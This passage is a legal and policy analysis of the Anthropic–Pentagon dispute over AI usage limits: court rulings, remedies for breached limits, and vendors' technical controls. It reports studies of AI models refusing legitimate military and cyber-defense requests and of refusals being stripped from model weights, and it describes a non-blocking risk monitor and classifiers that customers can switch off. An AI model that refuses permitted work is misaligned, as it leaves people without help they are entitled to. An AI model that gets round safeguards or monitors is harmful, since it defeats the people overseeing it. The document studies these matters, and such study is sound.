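The majority rejected the constitutional claims. It held that Anthropic received due process because it had prompt notice of the exclusion and a fair chance to contest it afterward. The First Amendment claim failed because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

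### Why the two laws produced different results

Much of the difference comes from the statutes, because section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 requires only a person. A judge could accept Lin's reading of section 3252 and Katsas's reading of section 4713 without contradiction. The notice rules also differ. Section 4713 normally requires the agency to warn the supplier first, but lets it delay the warning when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action.

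The courts were also judging different conduct. Lin reviewed the president's post, the order to contractors and the designation, and treated them as a single campaign. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing one exclusion from one department's supply chain, which on its own looks much more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

But the statutes do not fully explain why the courts disagreed. Both had to decide why the government acted, and both had Michael's memo. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish a critic, while Katsas concluded that they wanted a contract term. The judges also described the speech at issue differently. Lin identified it as Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's position, which officials had complained about in writing. The majority's summary mentions only the company's support for regulation, which had much less to do with the events of February.

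They also differed on how far to trust the government's stated reasons. An article in Just Security traces the problem to two lines of Supreme Court cases. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the justices refused to accept a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, and Lin relied on that decision. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), they deferred heavily to a national security rationale for the president's travel ban. The Supreme Court has not settled what a judge should do when a national security reason looks contrived.

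### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on dictionary definitions of key terms even though the legislative history points to a different kind of threat. The full court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to hear the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive. That is a small sample, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a ready argument.

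If the court grants the request, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders. The government's Ninth Circuit appeal of Lin's March injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Pressure that no court has reviewed

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other customers'. Since Hegseth never invoked it, no court has decided whether it could force a supplier to drop its conditions. Anthropic could have cited the act's regulations, which let a supplier reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon could have replied that these terms were not regular, because Anthropic had written a special usage policy for military customers. A successful order would have been simple to carry out, because the exceptions on Pentagon systems were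 only written terms and Anthropic would not have needed to retrain Claude.

Lin took the threat as evidence of bad faith, because a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. This reasoning is persuasive against the claim that officials feared sabotage. It is less persuasive against the argument about dependence, because a supplier's conditions are most dangerous to a customer that cannot do without the product.

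Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months during the phase-out, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that this contradicted the ban on other contractors using Claude (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A buyer that expected sabotage would not normally keep the supplier for another six months, but one trying to end its dependence on the supplier might have to. Because the president had threatened criminal consequences, Anthropic could not safely respond to the ban by withdrawing at once, though it had offered to help with the transition anyway.

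Governments can also put pressure on a vendor by means other than procurement. On June 21 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic block access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner commentary *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*. The article presents this as a step against unsafe models and does not link it to the Pentagon contract, but it criticizes the use of a narrow export power to stop Americans from using an American product at home. A company that needs the government's permission to release its products has reason to be cautious in other disputes with it.

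### What the next vendor can expect

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a model that runs on the company's own servers, with a filter that blocks any request to pick human targets without an operator's approval. The contract discloses the filter. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, the Secretary cannot designate the company, because it is not an adversary and has subverted nothing. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, the filter controls how the product operates and blocks a use, so the company is a supply chain risk, provided the Secretary also finds that excluding it is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

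On this reasoning, a vendor with working technical controls is more exposed to exclusion than one with only a contract clause. OpenAI's agreement lets the company run its models in the cloud and keep discretion over its own filters, so it fits the majority's definition at least as well as Anthropic's did. The difference is that the Pentagon has not chosen to exclude OpenAI.

If Lin's ruling stands, a vendor can refuse a term, explain its refusal in public and expect to lose the contract without losing the rest of its business. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its July 2025 award. Before Lin's March injunction, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company in alarm, and one partner had switched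 to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Lin's First Amendment ruling depends on public speech, so a vendor that refuses quietly would have to rely on her narrower rulings about the statute and about notice.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands as well, a careful Secretary can avoid most of Lin's objections by using section 4713 alone, completing the paperwork first and not posting about the decision on social media. The vendor could then challenge the exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, which has already adopted the broad definition. The exclusion would cover the vendor's work as a subcontractor, which may be most of a model developer's military business. It would not extend to other agencies unless their heads made their own findings, or to contractors' unrelated commercial work. Some contractors may still stop using the vendor's products altogether. Lawyers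 at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

A vendor that still wants a limit under those conditions would do best to settle it before the military comes to rely on the product, and to have the contract name a government official who can rule on doubtful cases at once. That would answer the Pentagon's most reasonable complaint, but the vendor would give up the power to interpret the limit. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's view instead, the vendor could keep that power without risking exclusion under section 4713, but only while the contract lasted.

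## Legal remedies when a limit is broken

Anthropic went to court over how the government may treat a vendor that insists on a limit. Suppose instead that the Pentagon accepts a limit and then breaks it. An understaffed overseas unit lets an AI model pick a man for a drone strike, and the strike kills him without an operator having approved the target. The unit has broken both the hypothetical statute and the contract clause that require an operator's approval. Assume that Congress and the vendor both hear about the strike within a week, although secrecy could easily prevent that.

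### The breach under a statute

The unit's superiors can stop the practice the same day, and a commander can bring charges for dereliction of duty, because a statute can create a military duty. In the first week, only these superiors have the power to prevent a second strike, but they may be the people who ordered the first.

Civilian prosecutors can bring charges only for a criminal offense, and the invented statute does not create one. The biological weapons law does, with a penalty of up to life in prison. The Justice Department would still have to choose to prosecute people who may have been following the administration's own policy, and the president could pardon them.

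Spending in breach of a funding ban violates the Antideficiency Act, because the ban leaves no money available for the forbidden purpose. An agency can suspend or remove an official who breaks the act. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. According to Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025), nobody has ever received a criminal penalty under the law, which dates from 1870. American Action Forum's *Antideficiency Act Primer* counts eight employees, including a naval officer, suspended or removed since 2005.

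The Antideficiency Act may not cover a ban that Congress enacts outside a spending law, such as the one in the invented statute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, has taken roughly that view. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, rejected it in *Antideficiency Act—Applicability to Statutory Prohibitions on the Use of Appropriations* (2009), finding no support for it in the act's text or history. Since the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, its narrower reading matters more in a criminal case.

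The Pentagon broke a funding ban in 2014. Section 8111 of that year's defense spending law barred it from paying to transfer a detainee out of Guantanamo Bay unless the secretary of defense notified Congress at least 30 days ahead. On May 31 the department sent five detainees to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier held by the Taliban, and it dated its letters to Congress the same day. On June 13 Republican senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for an opinion. GAO concluded on August 21, in *Department of Defense—Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014), that the department had spent $988,400 in violation of section 8111 and had therefore also violated the Antideficiency Act.

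The department had argued that the transfer was lawful whether or not it gave notice. GAO replied that this reading would make the notice requirement meaningless. The department also argued that the requirement was unconstitutional in this case because it interfered with the president's duty to protect American service members. GAO did not address that argument because it does not rule on constitutional questions. An administration could make a similar constitutional argument against a limit on AI targeting, probably with more force, since choosing targets in wartime is closer to the core of the president's role as commander in chief.

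GAO could only tell the Pentagon to report the violation to the president and Congress, as the law requires. It could not fine anyone or undo the transfer. If an agency fails to report within a reasonable time, GAO notifies Congress itself, but reporting can take years. GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* lists a September 2017 breach of a similar notice rule by the Labor Department, which reported it in October 2024. In testimony to Congress, GAO has recommended also requiring the Justice Department to report whether it will prosecute.

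Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could do so, but the Biden administration prosecuted nobody over violations that GAO had identified in the 2018–19 government shutdown. During the shutdown in the fall of 2025, the Pentagon paid troops from research, procurement and housing accounts, and President Trump maintained that this was legal. Congress usually responds to such disputes by withholding money, but David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, told Roll Call that this fails against an administration willing to spend without a valid appropriation.

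The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog, can open an investigation within days, demand documents and refer a case to prosecutors, but cannot order a unit to stop. The Secretary of Defense can block an investigation on national security grounds, and the inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

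Outsiders can rarely sue. A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy, and a law that lets private people enforce the rule. Super expects the Supreme Court to be skeptical of private suits under the Antideficiency Act, and courts have generally held that Congress lacks standing too. The family of someone killed has the clearest injury, but in 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by the family of two Yemeni men killed in an American drone strike, holding that decisions about such strikes belong to the political branches.

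Lawsuits work better against activities the military announces in advance. Environmental groups won court-ordered limits on the Navy's sonar training off California, but in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the Supreme Court lifted the two limits the Navy had challenged, deferring to the Navy's judgment about readiness.

### How a waiver removes the breach

If an official has lawfully waived the limit, the limit stays in force but the strike does not violate it, so GAO, prosecutors and inspectors have no grounds to act.

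Since December 2009, a rider in the annual spending laws has allowed the United States to export cluster munitions only if no more than 1 percent of their submunitions fail to explode, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024). The recipient must also agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets and away from civilians. The rider has no waiver of its own, according to Sun Journal's *Biden approves cluster munition supply to Ukraine* (2023).

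On July 7, 2023, the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine artillery shells with a failure rate that the Pentagon put at under 2.35 percent, which could be more than twice the limit. It relied on section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, which lets the president provide aid without regard to that act, the arms export law or the spending laws that fund such aid. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, to whom Biden had delegated this power, used it to approve up to $122 million. According to the text quoted by the Congressional Research Service, aid need only be "important to the security interests of the United States," and the word "vital" is reserved for sales, although the Sun Journal described the test as a vital national security interest.

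The administration used section 614 again for later shipments. On March 12, 2024, it announced a shipment that included cluster shells, and 11 days later Biden signed a spending law that repeated the 1 percent rule. Five notices to Congress between October 16 and December 2, 2024, covered up to $252 million more.

On July 13, 2023, the day officials confirmed that the first shells had arrived, the House voted 276 to 147 against an amendment to forbid the transfers. The rider still had some effect. It required the administration to make a written determination, justify it and notify Congress, which is why the sums are public. Ukraine also promised in writing not to fire the shells into populated urban areas, which is close to the rider's own condition on civilians.

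The Pentagon abandoned its own rule on cluster munitions more completely. A 2008 policy set the same 1 percent standard for American use after 2018 and allowed no waivers. In November 2017, the deputy secretary of defense replaced it with a policy that lets commanders use older munitions in extreme situations.

Congress could close the gap in the export rider by stating that section 614 does not apply to the rider. Under the invented statute on targeting, a waiver lasts 90 days, but nothing in the text stops the Secretary from sending the committees another notice on day 91.

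### The breach under a contract

A vendor that hosts the model can respond fastest by cutting off access, which the invented clause allows after a "material breach." The department may deny that a breach occurred, perhaps by arguing that an officer had approved the target in general terms. The vendor then has to decide whether to cut off access based on its own reading of the clause.

Tillipman notes that under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute must typically keep performing and seek relief later. The standard disputes clause has long had two versions. The basic version requires continued work during disputes that arise under the contract's own terms. The alternate version, used for work vital to national security among other things, extends that duty to claims of breach. A serious breach by the government can excuse the contractor from performing, but a contractor that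 stops work and later fails to prove such a breach is in default.

The vendor next submits a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. If the claim is above $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide it or set a date for deciding. The vendor can then appeal to an administrative board or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. A claim for money must state the sum. HealtheState, a medical software company, accused the government of misusing its software to support Army veterinarians. It lost its contract claim on appeal in March 2026 because of its "varied calculations and open-ended amounts," according to Bloomberg Law's *Software Company Loses Bid to Revive Contract, Copyright Claims* (2026).

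An AI vendor would struggle to put a figure on its damages, because the unapproved strike killed a man but caused the vendor no easily measured loss, except perhaps to its reputation. The man's family did not sign the contract and generally cannot enforce it. Instead of money, the vendor could ask for a ruling on what the clause means. A favorable ruling might restrain the department in future, but it would probably come after the military operation had ended.

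### Can a vendor get an injunction?

A vendor that wants to prevent another prohibited strike would prefer a court order to money. Federal courts generally do not order the government to honor a contract, because the Tucker Act sends contract claims to the Court of Federal Claims, which usually awards money. The vendor might therefore claim copyright infringement, arguing that the military was licensed to copy the model only for permitted purposes. Against a private customer, that argument could produce an injunction.

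A vendor cannot use a copyright suit to stop the government from infringing. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, the "exclusive action" for copyright infringement by the United States is a suit for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. The rule also covers a contractor that infringes with the government's authorization, so the vendor could not stop the integrator this way either. Patent owners face a similar rule.

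Even the claim for compensation might fail. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the military may never have copied it. If the unit has its own copy, the outcome depends on whether the limit is a condition of the license or a separate promise by the customer, since breaking a promise does not normally infringe copyright. "Customer shall not" reads more like a promise. Section 1498 also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, which could defeat a claim over copies made overseas.

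Bitmanagement, a German software company, had a strong copyright claim and still recovered little. In 2012 the Navy agreed that no more than 20 people at a time would use the company's 3D graphics program, and that a tracking tool would enforce the cap. From 2013 the Navy installed the program on more than 429,000 computers, and the tool did not work. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016 and lost at trial. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such cases, reversed in 2021 because the tracking was a condition of the license. The company asked for $85.9 million and won $154,400, about 36 cents per copy. The appeals court upheld the award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025).

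The method behind that award works poorly for a limit on what a product may be used for. Judges award the market price of the license that the two sides would have negotiated. That price reflects the owner's loss and ignores the government's gain. The court described the government as taking what amounts to a compulsory license. A vendor that would never have sold a license for unapproved strikes would therefore receive the price of one. If it charges $40 million a year and the unit accounted for 1 percent of the use for two weeks, a price based on use would be about $15,000.

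Willful misconduct does not increase the damages the government owes for infringement. The law firm Wiley's alert *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) describes how 4DD, a software developer, licensed 64 processor cores to the Pentagon in 2013. The program's copy detection was switched off for security reasons, and the lead contractor made thousands of unauthorized copies. While the two sides were negotiating a payment for some of the excess, an official ordered the deletion of every copy. The trial court fined the government about $1.1 million for destroying evidence and awarded 4DD $12.7 million of the more than $5 billion it sought.

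In July 2026, the Federal Circuit vacated the $12.7 million award in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) and sent the case back to the trial court. The trial judge had given weight to the program's later cancellation, which nobody could have foreseen when the infringement began, so 4DD may receive more. But the Federal Circuit also held that section 1498 does not allow extra damages for willful infringement. By September, 4DD had asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* (Lyskawa, 2026).

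### Termination, other transactions and integrators

While a vendor pursues its claim, the government can end the contract. Ordinary procurement contracts let the government terminate at any time for its own convenience, and it then usually pays for work done but not for the profit the vendor expected.

Washington Technology notes that the scope of the termination right OpenAI claims depends on undisclosed notice and cure provisions. A cure period would give the department time to correct the breach and keep the model. Tillipman points out that termination comes after the forbidden use and withdraws the technology from everyone, including people who obeyed the limit. The government might also refuse to accept termination. She cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement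 was ready.

An other transaction (OT) falls outside the ordinary dispute rules. The vendor therefore has no automatic duty to keep performing during a dispute, but it also has no guaranteed appeal and no contracting officer who must decide its claim by a deadline. The two sides can write their own procedure, which can be quicker than the ordinary one. For example, a vendor with enough leverage could bargain for the right to suspend a single use while an arbitrator decides the dispute within 48 hours. If the agreement has no dispute clause, the vendor might first have to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction.

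A developer whose only contract is with an integrator has to sue the integrator or persuade it to bring a claim against the government in its own name. An integrator whose main customer is the Pentagon has little reason to agree. Copyright claims are simpler because the owner needs no contract with the infringer. Bitmanagement and 4DD both sold through resellers and sued the government directly for copyright infringement.

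Working through an integrator may also give the developer its only realistic chance of an injunction. Courts can order a private company to keep its promises, so if the agreement requires the integrator to block unapproved targeting, the developer could ask a judge to enforce that term. The judge would have to weigh the public interest and would probably hesitate in wartime.

### Prevention and accountability compared

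| Who can act on the strike | Earliest likely action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| *Under the statute* | | |
| The unit's superiors | The same day | Stop the practice; discipline |
| GAO, usually when Congress asks | About three months, as in 2014 | A public finding |
| Congress | Hearings within weeks; money at the next spending law | Publicity; loss of funds |
| Justice Department, if the limit carries a criminal penalty | Months; it generally has five years | Prosecution, which nobody has yet faced under the Antideficiency Act |
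| *Under the contract* | | |
| A vendor that hosts the model | The same day | Suspension, at the risk of default |
| A vendor without control of the model | Years; Bitmanagement's suit took eight and a half | Money |

Of the outsiders in the table, only a vendor that hosts its model could prevent a second strike that week. If the vendor does not host the model, the contract prevents very little, because the department would lose only money, and perhaps not much, by ignoring the clause. The statute has more of its preventive effect before any breach, because military lawyers review operations and budget officers can refuse to release funds. Individuals can also be prosecuted under the Antideficiency Act, but not for breaching a contract. The American Action Forum suggests that the mere possibility of prosecution improves compliance with the Act, and quotes a tax official who testified that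 "we take it very seriously."

The government can in principle punish the people responsible for breaking a statutory limit, although an administration that approved the conduct is unlikely to do so. A contract suit punishes no individual, but it gives the vendor the power to demand evidence. GAO's 2014 finding was based largely on what the Pentagon told it by email, whereas the trial court in 4DD's case could penalize the government for deleting the copies and put that in a public judgment. A settlement creates no such record, and a vendor that wants more work from the Pentagon has a strong reason to settle.

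## Technical controls as a vendor's means of enforcement

A vendor that hosts its model could stop a second unapproved strike on the same day as the first, but only if its technical safeguards can detect one. How many of those safeguards work depends on who owns the computers the model runs on.

### How a vendor can stop a use

A developer can build some controls into a model by training it to decline certain requests. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, so it is present wherever the model is deployed. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, as the D.C. Circuit noted. It also trains Claude on a written set of general principles, which it calls a constitution.

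A trained refusal works immediately and without anyone on duty, but the model can judge a request only from the text it receives. A request to rank forty vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will study the list for an hour or a drone will strike the first vehicle on it. Both of the limits Anthropic refused to drop depend on how the model's output will be used.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read each request or answer and estimate how likely it is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system can block the exchange or send it to a person for review. The vendor can retune a classifier without retraining the main model, but a customer who controls the system can also switch it off. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues note in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) that such guardrails are much easier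 to change or remove than behavior trained into the model.

Account monitoring can reveal misuse that may not be visible in a single request. If an agency asks a model about the movements of one phone after another, only someone who can see the whole account will recognize mass surveillance. Vendors usually respond to a bad pattern by suspending the account. To monitor accounts, a vendor needs logs and staff whom the customer allows to read them.

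A vendor can enforce its limits over months by controlling updates. It can make the next version stricter, or stop supplying new versions and let the old one fall behind.

### Three places where a model can run

| Control | Vendor's own cloud | Classified network, through an integrator | Device in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work | Work, though the vendor may have relaxed them for this customer | Work until somebody retrains the model |
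| Classifiers | Can block a request at once | Work only if the customer leaves them on and lets them block | Often absent, because computing power is short |
| Account monitoring | Vendor can see patterns of use | Vendor sees what the customer shares | Vendor sees nothing while the device is offline |
| Updates | Vendor decides | Customer tests each version and chooses when to install it | Customer decides, and may never install one |
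| Suspension | Immediate | Usually impossible for the vendor | Impossible while the device is offline |

OpenAI's claim that it can verify its own red lines depends on its deploying only in the cloud, which puts it in the first column. Anthropic's military business was mostly in the second. Judge Lin's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) gives unusual detail about Claude Gov, the version for national security customers that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

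A drone that may lose its radio link needs the model on board, so it falls in the third column. FitzGerald and colleagues found that an organization that has a model's weights can remove most of its refusals with little loss of other abilities.

### Claude in the Venezuela raid and the Iran war

In late 2024, Anthropic put Claude on a Palantir platform cleared up to "secret," according to Scientific American. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that American forces had used Claude in the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

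Anthropic could not monitor or stop the Pentagon's use of its model, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also could not push an update without approval from both the government and its cloud provider, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), a republished WIRED report.

According to press reports in the court record, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had asked the contractor Palantir about this raid. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Because the company couldn't see into the system, asking the integrator was about the only way it could check how the military was using Claude, and the government then used the question as evidence against it.

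Neither exception clearly covered the raid, since people planned and carried out the capture of one man. The same is probably true of the Iran war, which began at the end of February. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in that war inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. If officers approved the proposals, however quickly, the use was outside Amodei's definition of fully autonomous weapons.

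The campaign would have been too fast for most outside checks. Just Security quotes a sworn Pentagon declaration that xAI's Grok contributed to Maven workflows that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours," an average of about one target every three minutes. The declaration also shows that Maven had a second model available, so operators might have given Grok any task that Claude refused.

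The Pentagon still wanted more assurance. It told the court in March that it was working with cloud companies to ensure that Anthropic's leaders could not change Claude on their own, according to the WIRED report. By then, Anthropic had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google reportedly accepted nearly the same wording in April.

Updates were the remaining means of control. The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as Bot Mutiny quotes it. That is partly right, because a military that depends on a model will eventually need a newer one. But the Pentagon's own tests would probably reveal a new refusal broad enough to hamper operations, though a vendor could more easily hide a rare one. Control of updates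 therefore gave Anthropic some influence over operations the next year, but none over operations that week. Anthropic had already given up some of this influence in February, when Amodei promised in a statement for the company to keep its models available during a transition "for as long as required."

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

When Microsoft faced a similar problem, it had much more control than Anthropic. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

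The company acted without a court order and cut off only particular subscriptions, a more targeted remedy than terminating the contract. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

Yet Microsoft had not learned the data's purpose from hosting it. Smith wrote that the company does not read customers' content in such an investigation and had relied on its own business records, including financial statements and internal messages. The records showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

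The shutdown came 50 days after the article. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to a later Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. JNS gives the same account but relies on the Guardian, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. If the account is right, Microsoft enforced its terms after the customer had already moved its data. The unit still lost the AI tools and had to rebuild its system with another supplier.

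### Project Nimbus

Israel had prepared for a shutdown like this in 2021, when Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian later obtained leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a finalized version of the contract. The Wire, which republished the investigation, reports that the contract forbids the two companies to restrict how Israel uses their products, even when a use breaches their terms of service. The companies also may not suspend or withdraw access if they find a violation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract.

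Both companies deny evading any legal obligations, but this is not a denial that the clauses exist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has pressed both companies over the contract, wrote in April 2026 that neither had taken action (*Google and Amazon*, 2026).

Google and Amazon presumably have the same technical means as Microsoft to disable an account, but using them would breach the contract. Google accepted those terms while its public pledge against surveillance that violates international norms was still in force, and the contract barred it from enforcing that pledge by disabling this customer's account.

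### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX has the most direct control of any vendor in these cases. Its Starlink satellites have carried much of the Ukrainian military's communications since Russia's invasion in 2022, and a terminal is useless without the network. SpaceX can determine a terminal's location and speed, and can refuse service based on either.

In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX for Starlink coverage near Crimea so that its sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography originally said Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage, but Isaacson corrected this because coverage there had never been on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk did order a shutdown in autumn 2022, during a Ukrainian advance in the Kherson region,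 and that troops lost contact. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's ability to control drones through Starlink. She did not object to soldiers using it to communicate. The restriction was at most partial, because Ukrainian forces continued to operate drones over Starlink. The network can measure a terminal's position and speed, but neither shows whether a drone is carrying explosives or medical supplies.

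The Pentagon responded with a new contract for several hundred terminals that let it, instead of SpaceX, decide where in Ukraine they would work, The New York Times reported in July 2023. By early 2026 SpaceX was using similar restrictions on Ukraine's behalf. It cut off fast-moving terminals to stop Russian drones from using the network, and then cut off any terminal in Ukraine that the Ukrainian government had not registered.

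### How often models refuse legitimate military requests

Trained refusals are the only one of these controls that reliably reaches a classified network, so their accuracy matters most to military users. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, asked US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write 221 questions that soldiers would commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. They put the questions to 31 public models. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't," and another model sorted the matches into refusals, evasions and admissions of ignorance.

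DeepSeek R1 performed best, answering 66.7 percent of the questions, while GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5 percent. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4 each refused 45.1 percent, although xAI had reportedly agreed by contract to allow every lawful use. A model's behavior can evidently differ from its vendor's policy. It can also change with a setting, as when Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 percent with its reasoning mode off and 16.6 percent with it on.

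These rates don't measure how often models would refuse soldiers' questions in ordinary use, because the veterans chose questions likely to be refused. EdgeRunner also tested public versions of the models, not ones adapted for government. It has a commercial interest in showing that general models fail soldiers.

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *ARMOR 2025*. They tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. One question asks when a unit may attack a target if it expects 15 civilian deaths. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions. GPT-5 Mini, which refused 94.7 percent of the veterans' questions, refused none of these.

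The form of the question probably explains most of the gap. Johns and colleagues removed violent content by hand, and choosing option B does not tell anyone how to do anything dangerous. The researchers still saw a few refusals, which words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger.

Cyber defenders face the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyzes 2,390 prompts from an authorized network-defense competition. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a legitimate request if it contained attack-related terms. Telling the models that the work was authorized made them refuse more often. Models cannot check this claim, and people trying to trick them make it too.

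### What wrong refusals cost and what right ones prevent

Models usually refuse flagrant requests. In a 2025 experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, eight models received 322 prompts asking for help violating the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts and the best refused more than 98 percent, but the violations were overt and easy to recognize. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) similarly objects that refusal tests miss the many doubtful cases in real conflicts.

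*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10.3 percent of them and scored 85.0 percent for legal compliance on the rest. Across all the models, disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent. The benchmark found no link between how often a model refused and how lawful its answers were, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a vendor's limits are working.

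Even an accurate filter can annoy a military customer when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a command sends a model 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 are forbidden. If the filter catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest, it blocks about 1,000 permitted requests a day, and more than 99 percent of its blocks are mistakes. To make wrong blocks about as rare as correct ones, the vendor would have to cut the error rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

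The filter could instead flag requests for a person to review. At two minutes each, 1,009 flags would take about 34 hours of work a day, or four to five people on full shifts. Review would work for a search through purchased location records, which can wait until morning. It would not help a ship's crew with a missile approaching, the kind of case that worried the D.C. Circuit when it wrote of models shutting down unexpectedly. The filter's value also depends on what the 9 blocked requests would have led to. If one would have killed a family, delaying a thousand memos may be justified, though the people delayed are usually not the ones the filter protects.

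### What technical control adds to a contract

Tillipman argues that technical enforcement may prevent forbidden conduct as it happens, which contract terms cannot do. Starlink supports this, because Ukraine's drones could not use the network off Crimea, and no clause or lawsuit would have stopped them that night. But the claim holds only if the vendor runs the service and can recognize the forbidden use from what it sees. SpaceX ran Starlink and could recognize the use because its limit depended on location. Microsoft ran its service but learned from a newspaper what it was being used for. On the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic could neither run the service nor recognize a forbidden use.

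A vendor that can act immediately also acts on its own judgment. Musk alone decided how much risk of escalation to accept over Crimea, and Ukraine had nowhere to appeal before the operation. Microsoft was more careful, reviewing records for weeks and discussing its decision with the ministry, but the ministry still had no neutral party to hear its side. In a contract dispute, both parties can argue before a judge, though the ruling may come too late to help.

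Buyers have learned from these episodes to limit vendors' technical control. Israel forbade suspension in advance, the Pentagon took over the map of Starlink coverage, Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request, and the June presidential memorandum directs agencies not to accept any vendor's power to block a use. A vendor can therefore keep a technical control only as long as its contract allows. OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack is itself a contract term, which the department can ask to change at the next negotiation. Altman seemed to know this when he told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them."

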